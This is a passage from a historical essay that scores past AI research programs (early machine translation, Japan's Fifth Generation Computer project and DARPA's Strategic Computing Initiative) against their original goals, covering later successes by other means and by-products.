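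Rule-based systems were used where the language was predictable or rough output was good enough. The best-known success was Meteo, a Canadian system that began translating weather forecasts in the mid-1970s. Xerox had its writers use a restricted form of English that another system, Systran, could translate more reliably. For most other work, translators preferred electronic dictionaries and, later, translation memories, which retrieve earlier translations of similar sentences.

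At the end of the 1980s, IBM researchers developed Candide, a system that relied on a large collection of existing translations instead of hand-written rules. It used the collection to estimate how likely each English word or phrase was to correspond to a French one, then translated new sentences by searching for the most probable result. Statistical systems of this kind became standard in the 2000s.

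Neural networks replaced statistical systems from 2016, when Google began to move its translation service to a network that processes a sentence as a whole and generates the translation piece by piece. The output was much more fluent, but Bar-Hillel had worried in 1960 about fluent sentences that hid errors. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. When other researchers showed professional translators whole documents instead of isolated sentences, the professionals preferred the human versions.

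Large language models can take an entire document into account, and many of them translate well despite being trained mainly on general text. They now compete with specialized systems at WMT, the field's annual comparison of machine translation. The organizers picked harder texts for the 2025 round because the usual ones had become too easy to show which systems were best. Quality is still generally lower for languages with little written material to train on, and people still check translations where an error could do serious harm.

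Current models plausibly translate Russian scientific articles, the material the American sponsors cared about most, as well as the average qualified translator, which was Bar-Hillel's standard. They probably also come close to the goal ALPAC described, English text that is "accurate, readable, and ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist."

### Scoring the program

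Early machine translation did not succeed on schedule. In 1959, the last year of Dostert's forecast, no system produced useful translations in any important field without human help. Around then, Bar-Hillel observed that nobody was even planning a center for partly automated translation, which he considered practical.

Whether Meteo was a late success depends on how much weight one gives Dostert's phrase "important functional areas". It used hand-written rules and worked in a real field, about fifteen years after the deadline. But weather forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns, and nobody extended the approach to unedited scientific text, which the American funding was mainly meant to translate. It seems fairer to call Meteo a by-product and score late success as a no.

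The program counts as a success by other means. The delay after 1959 is 57 years if neural translation in 2016 met the goal, and nearer 65 if only the language models of the 2020s did. The category is not a perfect fit, because Weaver had recommended statistical methods in 1949 and some early researchers tried them, much as the Dartmouth proposal had included simulated neurons. But by the early 1960s the field had dropped them, and most of the sponsors' money went to dictionaries and rules written by hand, which were not the method that eventually worked.

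Machine translation research had considerable by-products. When researchers programmed computers to parse ordinary sentences, they discovered that the grammars of the time allowed many more readings than anyone had noticed. The National Academy of Sciences committee regarded the effect on linguistics as the most important result of the whole effort, though Hutchins thinks many people would now dispute that. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and built a translation system that drew heavily on its work and was a forerunner of Systran.

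## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982–1993

Bar-Hillel had argued that a translation machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge and a way to draw the right inferences from it. Sixteen years after the ALPAC report, the Japanese government began funding a computer designed to draw inferences. The Fifth Generation Computer project had a ten-year schedule and a numerical speed target, so in one sense it is the easiest program so far to score. But its planners had also publicly described what such computers would do for society, and the verdict depends largely on whether one judges the project by its speed target or by those predictions.

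### The plan

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which directed Japan's industrial policy, wanted a fifth generation of computers that worked differently from existing ones. Engineers distinguished earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and, soon, chips with very large numbers of circuits. MITI also wanted to sponsor original research that other countries could use, rather than keep trying to catch up with Western computer makers.

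A committee at the nonprofit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) began studying the idea in 1979 and presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. In 1982 MITI and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with Kazuhiro Fuchi as research director. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, one of Fuchi's deputies. ICOT was to spend three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype, which was to have about 1,000 processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS).

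JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) defined one LIPS as one step of a syllogism per second. It put the computers of the day at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so the prototype had to be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, depending on which ends of the current and target ranges are compared.

MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second, 21 billion on the third and 3.6 billion on an extra year for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

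A forecaster in 1982 could have based an outside view on MITI's record. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, found that the ministry's earlier joint hardware projects had improved Japanese companies' skills, but most of its joint software projects had been embarrassing failures. Between 1966 and 1972, the Japan Software Company had a 2 billion yen subsidy to develop a common language for three manufacturers' computers, and it failed completely. A five-year project to automate software production ended in 1981 with about 20 tools, which supported a programming language that never caught on. The main exception was a ten-year project on recognizing images and Japanese characters, which helped Toshiba and Fujitsu develop products such as address readers for the post office. This record suggested that ICOT would probably build working machines but have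 trouble getting anyone to use the software.

### Logic programming

A conventional program is a list of instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead, and the computer works out which of them to use. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which grew out of research on machine translation, as Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, points out. A Prolog program can be as short as this:

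```
made_of(bell, bronze).
conducts(bronze).
conducts(X) :- made_of(X, Y), conducts(Y).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, in which ":-" means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and X and Y can stand for anything. The rule means that a thing conducts electricity if it is made of some material and that material conducts electricity.

Suppose a user asks whether the bell conducts electricity. Prolog looks for a line whose left-hand side matches the question. The second line is about bronze, so it doesn't match. The third line does, with X standing for the bell, and it replaces the question with two others: what the bell is made of, and whether that material conducts electricity. According to the first line, the bell is made of bronze, and according to the second, bronze conducts, so the answer is yes. Prolog has used three lines and so made three logical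 inferences, which would have taken 0.3 milliseconds on a computer running at 10,000 LIPS. Without any new instructions, the same program can also list everything that conducts electricity according to its lines.

Fuchi wanted to build a computer around inference because he thought language and reasoning both consisted of it. The rule that a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase forms a sentence translates almost word for word into Prolog. Once a programmer has entered a grammar and a dictionary in this way, Prolog can analyze a sentence by proving that it follows from the rules. Knowledge about the world and the rules of an expert system could take the same form. A machine good at inference would therefore be good at translating, answering questions and giving expert advice.

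An inference machine, which answers questions by applying logical rules, would have to be very fast, because in a realistic program many rules may match each question and every match raises further questions. But a computer can often explore several possibilities at once, and chips were becoming cheap enough to put hundreds of processors in one machine. Fuchi and his colleagues expected such parallel inference machines to replace general-purpose computers.

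Fuchi knew that the machine would also need facts and rules to work on, and he listed acquiring large amounts of knowledge among the unsolved problems. He looked for help from Cyc in the United States and from a Japanese electronic dictionary project that had split off from the Fifth Generation. ICOT was building the system's reasoning component and relying largely on others for the knowledge.

### The official targets and the vision of 1981

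The JIPDEC committee had described much more than a fast machine. It expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, with intelligence approaching that of a human being. They would write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Robots with human-like senses would work in nursing, farming and the deep sea. The committee even saw signs that computers could make farming and fishing efficient enough for Japan to feed itself. It also set figures for some basic applications:

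- translation between several languages, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation (people would correct the remaining 10%);
- answers to questions in a variety of professional fields, using at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules;
- a typewriter that takes dictation and a system that converses naturally, each with a vocabulary of 10,000 words;
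- a store of about 100,000 images that the computer could use in its reasoning.

The project that MITI funded was narrower. Furukawa's account lists its goals as developing the technology for such computers and building the prototype, and the only figures it gives are for speed and number of processors. Fuchi told a 1987 conference on machine translation that the project "does not directly include machine translation", although ICOT did study language processing. Kazunori Ueda, who had designed the core of the project's main programming language, likewise describes the technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) as systematic methods for processing knowledge on parallel computers.

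In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992), a German specialist in automated reasoning, says that the first report included a vision of knowledge-based computing for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the final targets. The mistake was natural, since the committee itself used the word "targets" for its translation and speech figures, and JIPDEC (1982), in the summary it published after the conference, still expected translating machines in the 1990s. It would be unfair to hold ICOT's engineers to the whole vision, but the planners had used it to argue for the project.

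### The machines and their software

ICOT began with Prolog and built single-processor workstations to run it. But Prolog could not express several activities running at once. Ueda solved this with the language Guarded Horn Clauses, which drew on earlier work by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and by Ehud Shapiro. Each rule begins with a test, called the guard. When several rules could apply, the computer chooses one whose guard holds and permanently discards the rest. If one part of a program needs a value that another part has not yet computed, the first part waits.

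This became the core of KL1, the language of all ICOT's parallel machines. But unlike Prolog, KL1 doesn't automatically go back and try another rule when the chosen one fails, so programmers had to write these searches themselves. Bibel conceded that KL1 was not a purely logical language but considered it the best compromise available at the time.

ICOT had planned for 1,000 processors, but its parallel machine had 64 by 1989. In the Los Angeles Times (1989), Fuchi called the progress very satisfactory, while an observer called it "quite a step down from 1,000 to 64." The final stage produced five parallel inference machines of different designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists their maximum sizes as 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors. These add up to 1,056, so ICOT reached its planned number only if the five machines are counted together.

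The speed target is also less clear-cut than it looks. ICOT's guide to its 1992 demonstrations, *Parallel Inference System*, gives 300,000 to 600,000 "reductions" (KL1's version of logical inferences) per second for one processor of the two leading models. It gives about 250 million per second for the full 512-processor machine, apparently by multiplying the single-processor speed by 512, which assumes that the processors lose no time coordinating. The test program only joined lists together, one of the simplest things a logic program can do. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Bibel and another invited evaluator put the performance at about 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range, and the second evaluator added that these "may not quite be the original LIPS".

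The guide's figures show how much the unit had changed. It equates 250 million reductions with 3.6 billion machine instructions, or about 14 instructions each. The JIPDEC committee had assumed that one inference takes 100 to 1,000 instructions. At that rate, 3.6 billion instructions per second would be only 3.6 to 36 million LIPS, well short of the target. Some of the difference was real progress, because ICOT had designed special instructions and efficient compilers to reduce the number of instructions per inference, but some probably came from the easy test.

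ICOT's programmers wrote a great deal of software in KL1, including a complete operating system of about 133,000 lines. They also wrote applications for chip design, theorem proving, genetic data analysis, language processing, legal reasoning from statutes and past cases, and playing Go. Bibel reported that several programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was encouraging at a time when few people had written large parallel programs.

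In 1992 MITI decided to give the software away, but most of it needed ICOT's own machines. The version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations was suitable for learning the language but too slow for large programs. MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, mainly to move the software to Unix.

### The evaluations of 1992

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to a closed workshop to assess the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) described them as researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. Shapiro (1992), whose own work had influenced KL1, called them the "Logic Programming Mafia." The speakers urged the two MITI officials present to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro compared the event to psychological warfare against those officials. Because the evaluators were hardly neutral, their criticisms are more informative than their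 praise.

Bibel called the project an outstanding success, judging it as a scientist by what the world would have lacked without it. ICOT had shown that a single logical language could serve for the design of the machine, the operating system and the applications, which most computer scientists had thought impractical. He thought it meaningless in basic research to check off the 1981 targets one by one, although he felt that ICOT had met the central ones. In his view, an economist would have to call the project a total failure because its economic impact was "probably close to zero", but he expected the impact to become enormous in the long run.

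Bibel also believed that logic had made programmers more productive by orders of magnitude. He based this on the amount of software ICOT had produced in about two and a half years, without comparing ICOT's programmers with people writing the same programs conventionally. Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but he and other supporters had hoped for proof that logic programming was superior, and the applications showed only that it was practical. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications once the machines were ready, but mainly on ICOT developing the applications in an artificial setting instead of having them written by people who needed them.

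In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992), Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States thought ICOT had proved that a whole computing system could be built on logic programming. He did not think such systems were so much easier to use that people would immediately switch to them, or that special hardware gave them a speed advantage. He attributed much of the disagreement about the project to confusion over whether it was basic research, where a negative result is still a result, or advanced development, which people expect to lead to products.

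In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, called the project a major success, mostly for its effect on Japanese software research and on how governments organize joint research. He granted that some of the estimates for speech processing had been overambitious, but he rejected the complaint that ICOT should not have relied on logic alone. He saw no alternative when the planners made their choice, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". This is a reasonable defense of the planners' judgment, but the lack of a better method in 1982 did not make logic programming any more likely to produce machines that converse.

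Bibel's economic forecast has not come true. More than thirty years later, logic programming is a specialists' tool, and general-purpose computers do not run on it.

### Why the hardware lost to ordinary processors

ICOT's processors had hardware support for the operations that KL1 programs perform most often. For example, each item of data carried a tag showing its type, which the hardware could check directly, while an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to do this. ICOT's design was therefore faster than an ordinary one made with the same technology.

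According to Furukawa, the speed of ICOT's single processors quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improved at the same rate, a specialized design that was four times faster at its own task would lose that advantage if it took three years longer to reach users. ICOT built only a few machines of each kind, whereas commercial chip makers sold processors by the million and could spend the income on the next model. The processors in the five parallel machines ran at 10 to 20 million cycles per second, while Intel's 486DX2, a personal computer processor released in 1992, ran at up to 66 million. Cycle speed is only a rough guide to performance, but this was a large gap for specialized instructions to make up.

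Bibel acknowledged the problem, though he was convinced that specialized machines would eventually win. Stevens recommended that government research concentrate on software for general-purpose machines and leave hardware to industry. ICOT did much the same in its follow-on project. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, compared the special machines with KLIC, a new version of KL1 for Unix workstations. KLIC used standard message-passing software where ICOT's machines had a dedicated network, and its performance on many processors depended entirely on that software.

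The special hardware also kept the software from spreading. Shapiro reported that participants at the workshop generally agreed the project would have had more influence if its programs had run on machines other people owned.

### The reaction abroad

The plan alarmed the United States and Europe as soon as JIPDEC presented it in 1981. Bibel recalled that some people spoke of a technological war. Stevens thought Western governments feared that they would lose their lead in basic research and that Japan would bring knowledge-based computers to market before anyone else could respond.

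Bibel considered four Western research efforts direct consequences of the Japanese project: the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in the United States, Britain's Alvey program, the European Community's ESPRIT program, and the ECRC, a joint research center that three European computer makers opened in Munich. American computer and electronics companies founded MCC in 1982 as a research consortium based in Austin, Texas. This was unusual because American competitors had worried that joint research would violate antitrust law, a risk Congress reduced with a new act in 1984. MCC became the first home of Cyc. Stevens agreed with Bibel about most of the four but described them as government-sponsored, which doesn't fit MCC, since its member companies paid for it. The American government's own response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative.

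The project also influenced which methods researchers elsewhere chose. Ross Overbeek, a colleague of Stevens at Argonne, wrote that Japan's commitment to logic programming led to sizable projects on it in the United States, Europe, Korea and elsewhere (Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*).

Bibel observed that by 1992, people who had expected Japan to take over the computer industry were calling the project a failure because Japan hadn't done so. The project's reputation therefore rests partly on what alarmed foreigners had predicted, much as Dartmouth's rests partly on promises its proposers never made.

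### Scoring the project

The project met its official targets roughly on time. The original ten years ended in March 1992, and by June the evaluators agreed that ICOT had reached the lower end of the target speed range with parallel machines running a logic language, as planned. A strict scorer could object that the largest machine had half the intended number of processors and that inferences, the unit of speed, had become easier to perform. The JIPDEC committee had also hoped for prototypes by 1990, which would make the success slightly late. These objections don't seem strong enough to change the verdict, because the project aimed to make inference at least a thousand times faster and ICOT came at least close to that.

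The project failed to achieve its public vision. Fifth-generation computers were not in wide use in the 1990s, and ICOT's own method never produced natural conversation or cheap, accurate translation. Meeting the speed target did little to bring these goals closer, since the main obstacle was knowledge.

As of 2026, other people have achieved most of what the committee wanted from computers. Phones take dictation with vocabularies far larger than 10,000 words. Language models hold natural conversations, answer professional questions, interpret images and write programs from ordinary descriptions. They also comfortably exceed the committee's targets for the accuracy and cost of translation for major languages. Robots are much further behind. They work in factories, warehouses and on some farms, but people still do nearly all nursing. The social goals depended on more than computers, and Japan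 still imports most of its calories.

The vision therefore counts as a success, though it came at least twenty years late and through neural networks instead of logic programs. The planners were right that AI needed massively parallel hardware and that special chips for it would eventually be worth building. Those chips multiply large tables of numbers instead of drawing logical inferences, and they developed from graphics processors for computer games, which had the mass market that ICOT's machines lacked.

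The project's by-products were mainly trained researchers and ideas. Hundreds of young Japanese researchers learned current computer science at ICOT or through its links with companies and universities, and Bibel thought Western scientists had come to treat their Japanese colleagues as equals. Furukawa considered Guarded Horn Clauses the project's most important achievement, and most speakers at the workshop also singled it out for praise.

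## DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

Japan's Fifth Generation plan helped persuade Congress to fund an American program. DARPA, the US defense research agency, set out the program in *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983 that put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The overall goal was a broad range of "machine intelligence technology", meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA also committed to three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The applications had very different results, so the verdict on the program depends partly on whether it is scored as one case or several.

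### The plan

DARPA's planners used a story about a radar to explain what was wrong with existing military computers. In a then-recent conflict, enemy aircraft approached the radar in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the center of the group until it lost all four. The solution was simple, but forces in the field couldn't add it to the program, so programmers at home had to spend several days writing and testing new software. DARPA expected users to be able to adapt an expert system much faster, because its rules are kept separate from the program that applies them.

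The planners arranged the work in layers. Chips and networks were at the bottom, followed by new kinds of parallel computer, then four abilities (vision, speech, understanding written language, and expert systems), with the three applications at the top. The applications were supposed to "pull" everything beneath them. For example, the vehicle's speed would determine how fast its vision software had to work, which would determine what computer it needed.

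The vehicle was the most demanding of the three. DARPA described a reconnaissance vehicle that would travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h. It would plan its own route from a digital map, change the route when it met an unexpected obstacle, and identify and report targets when it arrived. Extrapolating from laboratory experiments, the planners estimated that navigation would require an expert system that had 6,500 rules and applied 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

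The vehicle's vision system would require 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers therefore had to be roughly 250 to 3,000 times faster. They also had to fit on board and run on less than a kilowatt. One experimental robot at the time, which used vision to steer itself down corridors, needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved.

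DARPA set dated objectives for abilities such as vision and speech, but not for the 50 km drive. Vision software was to recognize crude objects in simple terrain by fiscal year 1986 and perform reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992. Speech software was to recognize 100 words from a known speaker in 1986. By 1992 it was to recognize sentences from any speaker in moderate background noise, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and natural grammar.

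### The dispute over dated applications

The program's two founders disagreed about whether to promise applications at all. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the program, describes the dispute from interviews and internal documents. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had conceived the program. He wanted to fund chips, computers and AI software as a "technology base" and see what they made possible, because he thought research results were too unpredictable to schedule.

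Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the program to Congress and the armed services. He thought "technology base" would mean little to them, and that they would want to know what they would get and when. Kahn saw this as NASA's way of working, which suits a single difficult system better than open-ended research. Cooper prevailed, and the three applications became the center of the published plan.

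They never settled the disagreement, and both left DARPA in 1985. Because Congress was paying for applications, work on them started at about the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. The companies building the applications had to begin with whatever technology they could buy.

Clinton Kelly, who organized the applications, made the schedule more ambitious than the specialists advised. He and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable for the vehicle. Kelly found their answers far too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and they compromised on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers still considered too hard. An outside view would normally have called for making the researchers' milestones less ambitious.

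### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, with early vision software from the University of Maryland. The vehicle was a white fiberglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a video camera on top. One program looked for the edges of the road in each image and calculated a line down the middle. A second program compared this line with earlier ones to check that it was plausible, and plotted a path for a third program to steer along. The computers were so slow that the vehicle tended to drive past the stretch of road shown in its latest image, and the second program then had to estimate where the road went.

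The vehicle passed its demonstrations. In May 1985 it drove 1,016 meters along a fairly straight road in 1,060 seconds, a little under 3.5 km/h. The rules allowed it to cover a quarter of the distance without its vision system, but it needed to for only about 15%. In November 1985 it had to reach 10 km/h, take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn around and come back, using its vision system the whole way. It succeeded, and did well again in June 1986. By November 1987 it could reach 20 km/h on a road and steer around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h.

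These drives were all on a test road, but the plan was for a vehicle that could cross open country. The vehicle first did so in August 1987, on a route it had chosen using map data and its sensors. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), an article by former DARPA staff, reports that in trials over about a year the vehicle covered several kilometers at a time, reached 5 km/h, and completed about 75% of its runs. The 5 km/h was a twelfth of the planned top speed.

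DARPA canceled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The army, its intended user, had never asked for it and had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and white, which would make it an easy target.

### How demonstrations displaced research

The demonstrations contributed heavily to this outcome. DARPA brought the first one forward by six months, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress, and later added a yearly preview of the technology for the next demonstration. Meanwhile, the university research that was supposed to supply the vehicle's vision started late. MIT got its contract in August 1985, after the first demonstration, and three other groups got theirs in 1986. Martin Marietta therefore used ordinary commercial parts. It chose its image processor, which Roland and Shiman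 call not particularly good, because it was available immediately and one of the Maryland researchers knew how to use it.

Following a road was also harder than expected. The vision software's performance varied from day to day with the light, and shadows, asphalt patches and mud tracked in by other vehicles caused errors. Maryland's first method sometimes reconstructed the road as folding back underneath itself. A second assumed that the ground was flat, and failed where it wasn't. A third could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

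Martin Marietta's engineers always had another demonstration due in a few months, so they looked for something that would work on the test track and used the flat-ground method despite its limits. One subcontractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a parking lot.

DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a test bed where university researchers could try out risky ideas, but it was rarely free. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests of their own. Researchers couldn't easily send their programs remotely either, because the company's computers used a different operating system and had no connection to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The speed requirements also caused trouble, because some of the most useful vision experiments are best done slowly.

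In November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, a review panel visited the site. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted it, and it was hard to justify at $3 to $4 million a year.

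The deadlines were not to blame for everything. Carnegie Mellon had its own vehicle and no demonstration schedule, yet as late as 1991 its researchers found that no single vision system could deal with every kind of road. Researchers also learned from the demonstrations how badly laboratory methods performed outdoors. An account sympathetic to DARPA, published by the Good Science Project, argues that for this reason the vehicle may have done more for research than the other two applications combined. But researchers could have learned the same lesson sooner and at lower cost in a program without fixed dates.

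### Navlab

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Navlab, was also part of Strategic Computing. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had doubted from the start that Martin Marietta would have time for experiments, so he supported a second project. Carnegie Mellon offered to build two vehicles for less than $1.2 million. It built one, a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate students, before budget cuts ended plans for the rest. At first Navlab moved at 10 centimeters a second.

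The breakthrough came from a method that Strategic Computing's planners had discounted. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, trained a small neural network on about 1,200 simulated images of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction. The network soon steered about as well as his colleagues' hand-designed software. In the early 1990s a successor system in a converted army vehicle reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student rode from Washington to San Diego in a later Navlab, working the pedals while the computer steered for 98% of the way. That vehicle's software combined ideas from the neural network with an explicit model of the road.

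Navlab is an important by-product of Strategic Computing, but the program deserves only part of the credit. Other programs paid for much of the later work, including the army vehicle, and an ordinary commercial laptop ran the third Navlab.

### The Pilot's Associate

The second application was meant to act as an extra crew member in a fighter aircraft. It would monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics and revise the mission plan, and the pilot could talk to it. DARPA expected that monitoring basic flight systems alone would take several thousand rules. Two teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft began work in 1986 with $22 million from DARPA, and the companies were willing to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter.

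Lockheed gave the first major demonstration in March 1988, in a cockpit simulator. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But the computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. This didn't worry the developers much, since they expected parallel computers to run the system in real time by about 1990.

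The more serious problems were in the software. Lockheed had built five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, threats, tactics and communication with the pilot. Each worked on its own, but when the engineers connected them, they followed different strategies and gave the pilot conflicting advice. The team solved this by adding a shared record of what the pilot seemed to be trying to do, and of the plans and actions that would serve each goal. All five systems then based their advice on that record.

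The engineers found no such solution for geometry. To give useful advice in a dogfight, the system had to recognize an enemy maneuver from its early stages and predict where both aircraft would be a few seconds later. Brachman and colleagues cite the lack of a general method for this as an example of why the system never reached pilots. By about 1991 it was clear that the air force would not be able to use it. The two officers who managed the program wrote that year that the attempt had exposed many gaps in the technology, and that exposing them was part of its purpose.

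### Naval battle management

The third application did go into use. The navy wanted one version at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor and another aboard ship. In 1985 DARPA's contractors installed computers in a room near the fleet's operations center. The contractors fed the computers the same data that the headquarters received, but kept them isolated so that mistakes could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each new version and told the developers what to change.

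The first expert system arrived in June 1986. It tracked each ship's readiness and helped the staff decide which ships to assign. According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 the Pearl Harbor system could cut planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. This is presumably a best case, and the account doesn't specify the tasks or who timed them. But the navy put the system into regular use, which is better evidence of its usefulness than the reported time savings.

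Carnegie Mellon developed the shipboard version. Most of the researchers there had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data that they hoped resembled the real data. They delivered an improved version twice a year. The system went to sea in 1986 on a six-month tour, although it was still too slow to keep up with events.

Both versions were more modest than the system DARPA had described in 1983, which was to infer the enemy's intentions, simulate the outcome of each possible response, and revise its own rules after every engagement. It was expected to need some 20,000 rules. The fleet headquarters had planned for five expert systems, and Roland and Shiman credit the project with giving the navy two that did useful planning and analysis. Like R1, the expert system that configured computer orders, these two worked in a field narrow enough for specialists to spell out the rules.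 The navy also wanted them, and they didn't have to interpret camera images.

### Speech recognition

DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in the mid-1970s but resumed under Strategic Computing because pilots and naval commanders were supposed to talk to their computers. The methods that succeeded were statistical. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 basic sounds plus silence. They used recordings to build hidden Markov models, which estimate how likely a given sequence of sounds is to produce the signal reaching the microphone.

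Sounds alone can't distinguish "right" from "write", so the programs also used statistics about which words tend to follow each other. They chose the words with the highest value of

P(signal | words) × P(words),

where the first term is the probability of the signal if the speaker said those words, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. Suppose that in a large collection of text "turn" occurs 1,000 times, and the next word is "right" in 50 cases and "write" in one. The signal fits both words equally well, so the first term is the same, but the second makes "turn right" 50 times more probable. The IBM translation system Candide, which learned from existing translations, used the same kind of calculation.

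By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy. Roland and Shiman report that the program kept its 10,000-word target throughout, and that systems that met it were running by the end. They list speech among the areas where results exceeded the plan.

That claim is hard to verify because they give no error rates and DARPA's objective did not include one. The closest check is the benchmark tests DARPA ran in 1992 and 1993, in which people read newspaper sentences aloud. The best systems could handle any speaker and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, twice the target, but they got more than one word in ten wrong even though the speech was clear and prepared. Many of them also took much longer to process a sentence than a person took to read it.

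DARPA seems to have met the target for vocabulary, natural sentences and unfamiliar speakers, though not with the accuracy a commander would want in battle. Progress was slower in the cockpit, where DARPA had aimed for a 200-word vocabulary in severe noise by 1989, but the Pilot's Associate used fewer than 100 words.

### The historians' verdict

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it. By then the agency had largely lost interest in machine intelligence and was concentrating on very fast computers for scientific calculation. It held no public review of what the program had achieved.

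DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the program in 1992 but later withdrew its support, and the two historians never got full access to the agency's records. They conclude that the program "failed for want of connection", meaning that it produced good components but couldn't combine them into intelligent machines. Apollo's managers could plan a complicated system in advance because all its parts existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing's managers had to schedule the use of parts that nobody had invented yet. Roland and Shiman therefore think Kahn was more realistic than Cooper about research, although they doubt that Congress would have funded the program without Cooper's promises.

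The missing parts were mainly in AI, and vision fell furthest short. In 1987 the planners dropped their goals of achieving reconnaissance in a changing environment by the early 1990s and of running vision software at a trillion instructions per second. DARPA had also paid two companies to develop an expert system that others could adapt to any field just by adding rules. Neither succeeded, and the applications relied on software written for each task. The program also supported several of the first practical computers with large numbers of processors, but this faster hardware didn't solve the problems in vision or expert systems.

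Roland and Shiman also mention that DARPA may fail in 85% of what it attempts, which they treat as normal for an agency that takes large risks. The remaining 15% is a weak basis for a success prior, because they offer the figure as a rough impression, without listing projects or defining failure.

Strategic Computing's most cited by-product is DART, software that planned the transport of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA added it after the original plan. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART contributed enough to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. A more generous version, common in AI textbooks, is that DART repaid thirty years of DARPA's investment in AI. Both versions seem to come from people with an interest in the agency's reputation, and neither usually comes with a calculation. DART was clearly useful, but its exact value is unknown.

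### Scoring the program

The land vehicle did not succeed, either on time or late. It met its demonstration milestones, but these were much easier than the 50 km reconnaissance drive, and DARPA canceled the vehicle years before the final vision objective was due.

Other people have since achieved most of what DARPA wanted from its autonomous land vehicle. As of 2026, Waymo, which grew out of DARPA's driving contests of the 2000s, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and Chinese companies run similar services. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, 28 years after the target date for the program's last vision objective. Traffic makes city streets harder than open country in some ways, but they are easier in others because the company can map them in detail beforehand. Experimental military vehicles can also drive themselves off-road,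 though armies still steer most of their ground robots by remote control. All these vehicles depend heavily on neural networks trained on examples. The land vehicle therefore counts as a success by other means, though there is some doubt about whether anyone has yet matched the full cross-country mission.

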